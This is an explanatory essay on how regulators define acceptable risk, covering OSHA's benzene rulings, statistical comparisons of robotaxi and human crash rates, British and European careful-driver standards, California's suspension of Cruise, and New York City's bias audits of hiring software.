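The case depended on two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. OSHA relied on the first, which requires limits on toxic materials to ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. The second defines a safety standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens read this definition to mean that OSHA had to find workplaces unsafe under the existing limit before tightening it. He added that "safe" does not mean free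 of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that exposure at 10 ppm posed a significant risk that a lower limit would reduce, before deciding how low the limit should go.

Stevens worried that without this precondition, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit, since employers used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens and any risk would justify the lowest feasible limit. He also noted that OSHA had not followed its own reasoning. If no exposure was safe, OSHA should have required each industry to go as low as it could, and some unions thought that certain industries could get well below 1 ppm. Instead, OSHA had set a single limit for all of them, largely for administrative convenience.

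OSHA had also left it to the industry to prove that a safe level existed. Stevens instead placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. Powell did not join this part of the opinion, so it had only three votes.

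The same part comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors significant. He left OSHA to decide where between the two a risk becomes significant, and wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

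These figures differ by a factor of a million, but they may not measure the same thing. Read literally, the first is the risk from a single drink and the second is the risk from regular exposure. Five drinks of water a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks, so at one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 8,000. That is only eight times smaller than one in a thousand. Stevens may have meant the risk from a lifetime of drinking water, in which case the two risks do differ by a factor of a million. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit avoids this ambiguity because it applies per flight hour.

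Justice William Rehnquist voted with the plurality for a different reason. He thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how to weigh future deaths against the cost of preventing them, a choice that belonged to elected legislators. In his view, better evidence from OSHA would not have solved this problem.

### The dissent

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of demanding knowledge that nobody had. Leukemia could appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure to benzene. Employers had rarely kept adequate measurements, and the 10 ppm limit was less than a decade old, so direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would not be available for the foreseeable future. Any estimate would have to rest on arbitrary assumptions. Marshall argued that workers would bear the risk in the meantime, and that a demand for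 numbers would either paralyze OSHA or force it to "deceive the public" with speculative ones.

Marshall was right about the evidence, but the plurality had demanded less than he feared. Stevens said that OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability. Powell wrote separately that the law did not require a numerical estimate where no known method could produce a reasonable one, a point the four dissenters accepted. Marshall himself recognized that, on a lenient reading of the plurality opinion, OSHA could reissue the same rule if it reviewed the evidence and concluded, using cautious assumptions, that the risk was significant.

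The lenient reading still left OSHA without much guidance. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who joined the plurality, admitted that it was difficult to say precisely what it meant to quantify a risk "sufficiently". Stevens suggested a way to act under uncertainty. OSHA could, for example, set the limit at 5 ppm, require medical tests at lower exposures, and tighten the limit if the tests showed that it was too high. This would have given workers some protection sooner, but it would have corrected mistakes slowly because the disease can take 20 years to appear.

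### Cotton dust and the role of costs

The benzene decision left open whether OSHA must also show that a limit's benefits justify its costs. Powell thought it must, but the rest of the plurality did not decide. The question came up again a year later in a case about cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. A Senate committee had reported that the disease affected up to 30% of workers in some rooms of some cotton mills, so the risk was plainly significant.

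In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's cotton dust limits without requiring a cost-benefit comparison. The textile industry had wanted OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. The government and the unions replied that Congress had already weighed them when it told OSHA to protect workers as far as feasible.

Under the two cases together, OSHA may not impose a new limit, however cheap, unless it can show that the risk is significant. Once it shows this, it sets the most protective limit that the industry can achieve and survive. A small difference in the evidence can therefore greatly change what employers must do, so the undefined word "significant" is the most important part of the rule.

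According to a Justice Department brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in textile mills, and they unanimously recommended medical surveillance for the workers. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor nevertheless found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce.

### The same limit, nine years later

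OSHA fixed its arsenic rule first. In 1978, it had cut the exposure limit from 500 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter of air, which it considered the lowest feasible level. In *Occupational Exposure to Inorganic Arsenic* (1983), OSHA added an assessment of how large the risk was and whether it was significant. It did not need to change the limit, because some quantitative evidence of the risk already existed.

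OSHA had to make a new rule for benzene. It published the proposal, *Benzene* (1985), in December 1985 and scheduled hearings in four cities for the following spring. NIOSH's comments show how the central question had changed since 1977. OSHA now asked whether a 1 ppm limit would substantially reduce a significant risk, as well as whether it was feasible. Unions took the agency to court while the rule was pending, and in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, the D.C. Circuit described it as undisputed that benzene posed significant health risks.

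The evidence had also improved. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987), published five months before the final rule, estimated each worker's total exposure in ppm-years (one ppm-year is a year of work at 1 ppm) and compared the number of leukemia deaths with the number expected.

| Total exposure (ppm-years) | Leukemia deaths as a multiple of the expected number |
|---|---|
| Less than 40 | 1.1 |
| 40 to 199 | 3.2 |
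| 200 to 399 | 11.9 |
| 400 or more | 66.4 |

Someone who worked for 45 years at the old limit would accumulate 450 ppm-years and fall into the highest group. At 1 ppm, the total would be 45 ppm-years, just inside the second group. The multiples are imprecise. Even for all the workers together, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 6.4 times the expected number, and the individual groups were smaller. But the results did provide the relationship between dose and risk that OSHA had said in 1978 it could not establish.

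OSHA issued the final rule, *Benzene* (1987), in September 1987, nine years and seven months after the first one. The limits were again 1 ppm over eight hours and 5 ppm over a short period. According to *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (Mirer, 2016), OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, a common assumption for carcinogens, the old limit would have meant about 100 deaths per 1,000. At least one other estimate for 1 ppm is 5 per 1,000, still well above Stevens's example of one in a thousand.

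The estimate made the limit much easier to defend. Anyone who wanted to return to 10 ppm had to explain why a risk of roughly one in ten was insignificant, or find a mistake in the calculation. The estimate also showed that 1 ppm was not a safe level, since the remaining risk was ten times the one-in-a-thousand benchmark. Feasibility was the only reason not to set the limit lower.

The new rationale still did not explain why the limit should be exactly 1 ppm. Mirer points out that if OSHA had chosen 1 milligram per cubic meter as its round number, the limit would be three times stricter. He is not a neutral observer, since he took part in the 1987 rulemaking as safety director of the United Auto Workers, but this point depends only on a unit conversion. NIOSH now recommends a limit of 0.1 ppm.

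### What the delay cost

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study by researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that 9,600 workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene during the delay and another 370 breathed more. It calculated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional leukemia deaths. Using the rate given by the industry's witness, the estimate would have been about three deaths.

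The upper end of the Mount Sinai range is 16 times the lower end, which supports Marshall's view that the risk was very hard to quantify. The total also includes deaths that a stricter limit might not have prevented, since the 370 most heavily exposed workers were already exposed to more than the old limit allowed. Still, even the lowest estimate is ten times what the industry's figure implies, and if that estimate is roughly right, the delay led to dozens of deaths.

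The duty to justify the limit probably caused only part of the delay. After the Supreme Court's decision, OSHA took two and a half years to publish its risk assessment for arsenic, but almost five and a half to propose a new benzene rule. The comparison is not exact, because the arsenic evidence was easier to work with. But in 1978 OSHA already had an estimate from the industry's own witness that implied a lifetime risk of about 1 in 2,000. It could have argued that this risk was significant and that the true figure was probably higher. A court might have rejected the argument, but OSHA would have made the finding that Stevens said was missing.

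The burden of proof matters more when a regulator has no such estimate. If OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not, the existing limit stays in place when evidence is lacking, and employers have little incentive to fund research that might lead to a stricter one. If employers instead had to prove that exposure was safe, a lack of evidence would favor stricter limits even at very low doses, because nobody can prove that a tiny dose of a carcinogen is harmless. Stevens proposed an intermediate limit with continued testing to avoid both problems, and OSHA could have tried this as early as 1980.

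### The test in 2026

Marshall was certain that the plurality's approach would "not stand the test of time", but it appears to remain in force in 2026. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, describes the plurality's reasoning as still influencing how OSHA makes rules. OSHA's 2025 proposal to amend the benzene standard concerns respirators rather than the plurality's test or the limit.

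OSHA applied this duty in its 2016 rule on crystalline silica, a dust that damages the lungs. As AIHA's *Silica Exposure by the Numbers* (2016) records, OSHA found that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit would substantially lower it. OSHA considered the risk remaining at the new limit significant too, but chose 50 micrograms per cubic meter because this was the lowest level feasible for all the affected industries. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018) reports that OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year at an annual cost of just over $1 billion. Employers and unions challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court upheld it in December 2017.

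OSHA can therefore meet the test when it has good evidence and enough time, but it must do so separately for each substance. When Mirer wrote in 2016, the limits for dozens of other chemicals had not changed since 1971.

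## Crash rates and the question of whether automated cars are safe enough

Robotaxis now carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Engineers class them as Level 4 vehicles, meaning the software does all the driving within set limits, such as a particular area or type of weather, and needs no driver on board. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026.

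When OSHA wrote its first benzene rule, it could not link deaths to particular exposures. Regulators of automated cars have better data because they can count crashes per mile and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. The comparison depends on which human drivers they choose and which crashes they count. Even if automated cars crash much less often, regulators must still decide whether to tolerate a specific failure.

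### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the software fails and gives up control, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Outsiders used the number of test miles per disengagement to rank the companies.

The figure depends heavily on what a company counts. A test driver may take over because the car is about to hit something, because it is stuck behind a delivery van, or out of caution, and the company decides afterward whether safety required the takeover. The figure also depends on where the company tests. Suppose two companies have equally good software, which needs help once every 20,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 2,000 miles downtown. If one company tests in the suburbs and the other downtown,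 the first will look ten times better.

A company can also improve the figure by testing poorly. It can avoid difficult streets, or it can tell test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the tests more dangerous.

Even if companies had counted disengagements honestly, the figures would have left out the most advanced cars. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* explains that companies did not have to report disengagements for driving under deployment permits, which cover regular service rather than testing. The figures therefore stopped including robotaxis around the time the public could start riding in them.

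The DMV proposed to replace these reports, and its new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a DMV memo, lists braking events, miles traveled, system failures that affect driving, and immobilized vehicles. Some of these measures are also weak proxies for danger. Hard braking, for example, is the right response when a child runs into the road. Mileage is more useful because calculating a crash rate requires it.

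### Choosing a human baseline

A crash rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by the miles driven. If robotaxis have 1 crash per million miles and human drivers have 4, the robotaxi rate is 75% lower. An error in the human rate affects this comparison as much as an error in the robotaxi rate, and the human rate is harder to measure.

Human drivers report a far smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered any physical contact, however slight. Human crash statistics come mainly from police reports, which usually cover only crashes with damage above a threshold ($1,000 in California, $300 in Arizona), and many drivers don't call the police even then. Comparing every robotaxi scrape with only the human crashes reported to police would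 make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

One solution is to raise the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Waymo relies on a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so researchers divide the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. On Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a corrected rate of 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. The correction is larger for property-damage crashes. Waymo lists the unreported share on its page as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would multiply the police figure by 2.5 or 3.3.

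Another solution is to lower the robotaxi figure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) does this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without an actual crash, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. This method involves a lot of judgment, but it does not require an estimate of how many crashes people do not report.

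Crashes and crashed vehicles are also easy to confuse. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so its rate is comparable only to the rate for crashed vehicles.

Location can matter more than any of these choices. Waymo and the IIHS researchers both exclude freeways. Waymo weights its human baseline toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while the researchers use whole urban areas. The table compares their figures for injury crashes.

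| City | Human rate per million miles, IIHS | Human rate per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, IIHS data | Waymo's reduction, Waymo data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the under-reporting correction explains nearly all of the gap between the two human rates. In San Francisco it explains far less, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting toward dense, crash-prone streets. The two sources also cover different years. Across all cities, they show nearly the same reduction, 81% and 82%, but large differences between cities partly cancel out in these totals.

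Mixing the two sources would give a third, wrong answer. Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is only 47% lower than the IIHS human rate, but it includes minor incidents that the IIHS researchers removed.

### Waymo's results and the objections to them

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), written for Waymo by Kristofer Kusano and five colleagues, is the latest of the three peer-reviewed papers behind the company's safety figures. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, through January 2025, and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those causing any injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians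 were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% less frequent. Across all crash types, serious-injury crashes were 85% less frequent.

Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The percentage is uncertain because there were so few crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99% if the human figure is exact. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes with injuries, of which Waymo's cars had 88, against an expected 169.

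The IIHS study, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, offers an outside check. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that people would or might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. For crashes with cyclists, the rate was 19% higher, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times the human rate.

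The check is not fully independent, because companies file the crash reports themselves and the mileage comes from Waymo. Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so the researchers could not calculate rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types instead of rates. It covers every company that files federal reports, and its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, this method cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

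Some critics think the human average is too easy to beat. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues make the related point that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that a stricter baseline would require knowing how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which nobody knows.

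Waymo has evidence on a somewhat stricter baseline. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models. This suggests that old cars don't explain the difference, but it does little to show how much drunk drivers contribute to it, since they can drive new cars too.

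Another problem is that nearly half of Waymo's cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. When the car was empty, 81% of crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when it was occupied. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag point is a good reply, because crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

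Waymo is less convincing when it argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased, because the effect of added robotaxi traffic depends on what each trip replaces. At Waymo's injury rate, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or stayed home, every mile of the trip adds risk.

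Quartz (2026) reports two further reservations from analysts: the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The results may therefore not carry over to new places, and they support only limited conclusions about deaths.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and a regulator wants to know whether its death rate is below some value *r* per mile. If deaths occur independently at rate *r*, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing none:

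P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the company needs this probability to be 5% or less. That requires *rn* to be at least 2.996, so the fleet has to drive about 3/*r* miles without a death. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

3 ÷ (1.2 / 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

The same arithmetic gives the three billion flight hours needed to test aviation's one-in-a-billion limit directly.

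Even a fleet twice as safe as the average American driver would usually fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 22%. After one death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Waymo has now driven more than 250 million miles, but the rule works only for a fleet with no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving any company's Level 4 cars through 2024, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Over Waymo's 50 million miles in that period, human drivers in the same cities would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

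The number of miles required also depends on the baseline. The figure of 1.2 counts deaths on all American roads. Human drivers in the IIHS data, which excludes freeways, had 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. A company that used this baseline would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. If a regulator wrote "safer than a human driver" into a rule without naming the baseline, a company could use either figure.

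The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but robotaxi companies keep changing their software. Suppose a company releases a new version after every 25 million miles. If one version causes no deaths, the rule shows only that its death rate is below 12 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the American average. Ten such versions together reach 250 million miles, but the combined record limits only their average death rate. It would be compatible with nine flawless versions followed by a tenth with ten times the average driver's death rate.

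Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles make up most of its total. It also says that its crash data are not meant to show whether the cars are "safe enough". It judges that with a safety case and a set of tests that each new version must pass before release. This approach is reasonable, since nobody can wait for 250 million miles of driving before approving an update, but it means that Waymo makes the most important judgment itself, before the public data exist.

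Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. Over 25 million miles, human drivers would be in about 94 injury crashes by Waymo's baseline, compared with about 17 for Waymo's cars at their current rate. If a new version crashed as often as human drivers, the change would be detectable within a few million miles. But injuries are a proxy for deaths, and a rare fatal failure could go undetected in a fleet that avoids most ordinary collisions.

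### The careful and competent driver in Britain and Europe

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets Britain's safety standard in words instead of numbers. It requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally".

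The law commissions that reviewed the subject offered three possible standards. Automated cars would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, so the commissions left the choice to the government.

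The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft safety principles in June, and the consultation on them closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The minimum standard in the draft is a careful and competent driver, described through behavior such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Comparisons with human drivers must use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which is the stricter baseline that Waymo considers hard to measure.

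The government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash statistics arrive after the decision to authorize a vehicle. A million test miles is also too few to show anything useful about a developer's death rate.

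Behavior is easier to test, but the standard is still vague. Members of the public in government workshops found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. British officials are adapting the framework that driving examiners use. In its work on lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority compares the car with someone good enough to enter training as an examiner, which is probably a higher bar than passing an ordinary driving test. The British government also expects that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. This is plausible, but a car can pass every test and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought of.

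The draft is fairly clear that an average improvement in safety is not enough. It requires cars to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so fewer deaths among passengers would not make up for more deaths among cyclists. A car that ignores traffic lights in some rare situation would also violate the first principle, however few crashes it had. But the secretary only has to give the principles "particular regard", and the draft does not specify how many violations would rule a vehicle out. After authorization, the secretary must report on the fleet's safety every year and can use the Act's enforcement powers, but the government does not have to act at any particular crash rate.

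European approval rules are moving toward a similar standard. A draft regulation from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle rules many countries use, calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The British government expects it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it. National approval authorities would decide whether a system meets the standard. Manufacturers would have to submit a safety case, show that their organization manages safety properly, and report on their cars' performance in service. The overall aim is a system "free from unreasonable risk". As in aviation, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, but the general standard sets no target probability like the FAA's.

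### Cruise and the power to suspend

California's DMV decides which companies may test or deploy automated cars in the state and can suspend their permits. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to a press report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the state accused the company of lying about footage of the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and never recovered.

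Earlier in 2023, Cruise had claimed that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. Outsiders had trouble checking this because Cruise, unlike Waymo, did not publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people would or might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate. Even with the mileage, a crash-rate study would have counted the October crash as one more crash with a serious injury. It would have missed the most troubling part: after another driver caused the first impact, the robotaxi moved again and probably made the injuries worse.

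The DMV did not need to show that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers on average. But there is a serious argument that it should have considered the average anyway, because people still make their trips when robotaxis stop running. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's safety record drives a million miles a month. If human drivers take over those miles during a suspension, the IIHS figures imply about 1.2 more injury crashes each month. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that modeled the effects of earlier and later release over many years. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

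That argument works when the choice is between robotaxis as they are and no robotaxis. It is much weaker when the company can repair the fault, because the current fleet should then be compared with a repaired fleet that doesn't drag people. A lower average crash rate is no reason to leave the fault in place, but it may be a reason to keep the suspension short or limit it to the conditions in which the fault could recur.

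Recalls make it easier than suspensions do to address a specific problem without judging whether the whole fleet is safe enough. In May 2025, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions, even though its overall record was already much better than that of human drivers. Opening an investigation doesn't require that judgment either. The federal accident investigator opened one in 2026 after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

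The DMV also accused Cruise of deception, which a recall would not have addressed. A regulator that relies on a company's own reports cannot calculate a trustworthy crash rate if the company hides or misdescribes crashes, so it has reason to punish dishonesty even when the crash rate looks good. Because the DMV's suspension covered both the dangerous behavior and the alleged deception, it is difficult to tell how the agency would have treated an honest company whose cars had the same fault.

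California's rules of April 2026 set stricter requirements for permits, safety cases, reporting and enforcement (Inside Global Tech, 2026). The state's Public Utilities Commission continues to regulate robotaxi services separately. The DMV had also proposed that companies report the notices police issue when their cars break traffic laws. These notices record specific failures that a crash rate would miss, such as a car running a red light without crashing.

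## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in New York City have had to commission an independent bias audit of each tool every year and publish a summary of the results. The requirement comes from Local Law 144 of 2021, the first law in the world to mandate such audits for commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Each audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool favors applicants of one sex or race with how often it favors applicants from the group it favors most.

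New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a defined number for their hiring software. No value of that number allows the agency to stop an employer from using the software. California's DMV had the opposite problem with Cruise, because it could suspend the company's permits but had not set any limit on crashes.

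### The impact ratio

Suppose a tool screens applications for a job and advances 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Men have the higher selection rate, so they are the baseline, and the impact ratio for women is

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

The final rule from DCWP (2023) requires auditors to do this calculation for every race, ethnicity and sex category in a federal workforce report, and for combinations of these categories, such as Hispanic women.

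For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap, because employers choose their own cutoff scores. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions of the same width, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median. The published ratio is 45/55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of all applicants, about 12.2% of the first group and 7.8% of the second get an interview, and the ratio falls to 0.64. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that the required metrics do not reflect how employers use the tools.

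### The four-fifths guideline

People in American hiring judge an impact ratio against 0.8. That figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces the federal ban on job discrimination. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it.

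The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A lifting test with a ratio of 0.6 for women might be lawful for firefighters and unlawful for receptionists. A ratio below 0.8 therefore means that the employer may have to justify the procedure, not that the procedure is unlawful. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb".

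The guideline works poorly when there are few applicants. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and a tool picks eight of the 20 at random. Only an even split of four men and four women gives a ratio of at least 0.8, and every other split gives 0.6 or less. The chance of an uneven split is 65%, so the tool would usually fail even though it ignores sex.

The guideline can miss a real difference when there are very many applicants. If a tool advances 50% of 100,000 men and 45% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes. But 5,000 fewer women advance, and the gap is about 22 times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance. The ratio also stays close to 1 when a tool advances nearly everyone, even if rejection rates differ greatly. If 98% of men and 90% of women advance, the ratio is 0.92, although the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

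The 1978 guidelines let the agencies consider statistical significance alongside the ratio, which helps with both small and large samples. DCWP based its audit on the ratio alone. Before the rule became final, one public commenter objected that fairness "cannot be boiled down to a simple impact ratio" and that an auditor must also consider whether the scores are valid. Without evidence of validity, a reader of the audit cannot distinguish the firefighters' test from the receptionists' test.

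The guidelines are losing official support. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the federal agencies replied that the opinion relies heavily on a Supreme Court justice's concurrence that no other justice joined.

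On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule rescinding most of its version of the Uniform Guidelines for White House review. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that the guidelines still apply to private employers until the rule takes effect, which the EEOC projected for January 2027. Rescission would not repeal Title VII, so applicants could still sue over adverse impact. But they would probably have to sue without the EEOC's help, because National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) reports that the federal government has turned away from such cases.

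### A published number with no passing value

DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths guideline, but it did not adopt that guideline's 0.8 threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a low one, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law's penalties, $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, apply to employers who skip the audit, fail to publish the summary, or fail to notify applicants.

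An employer with a bad audit has a reason to hide it, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under Title VII. Hiding it also carries a risk, since one violation at the maximum penalty costs $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a federal case can cost much more, but the settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was only $365,000. Hiding a bad audit may still be cheaper as long as the city rarely fines anyone.

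Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output exclusively, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives a tool's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each, but not to one that uses the same tool and gives its score 30% and the other criteria 35% each. Applicants have no way to check which weights an employer uses.

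### What researchers and state auditors found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for bias audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues verified the results and found that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the hiring software, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

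Employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. They may use no automated tool, may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has violated the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The rates may differ elsewhere because the sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

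Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, which may reflect which audits employers chose to publish as well as how fair the tools are. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

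Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published through early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This contradicts Wright and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Wright and colleagues had only 13 distinct reports, so their nine low ratios could have been spread over most of them.

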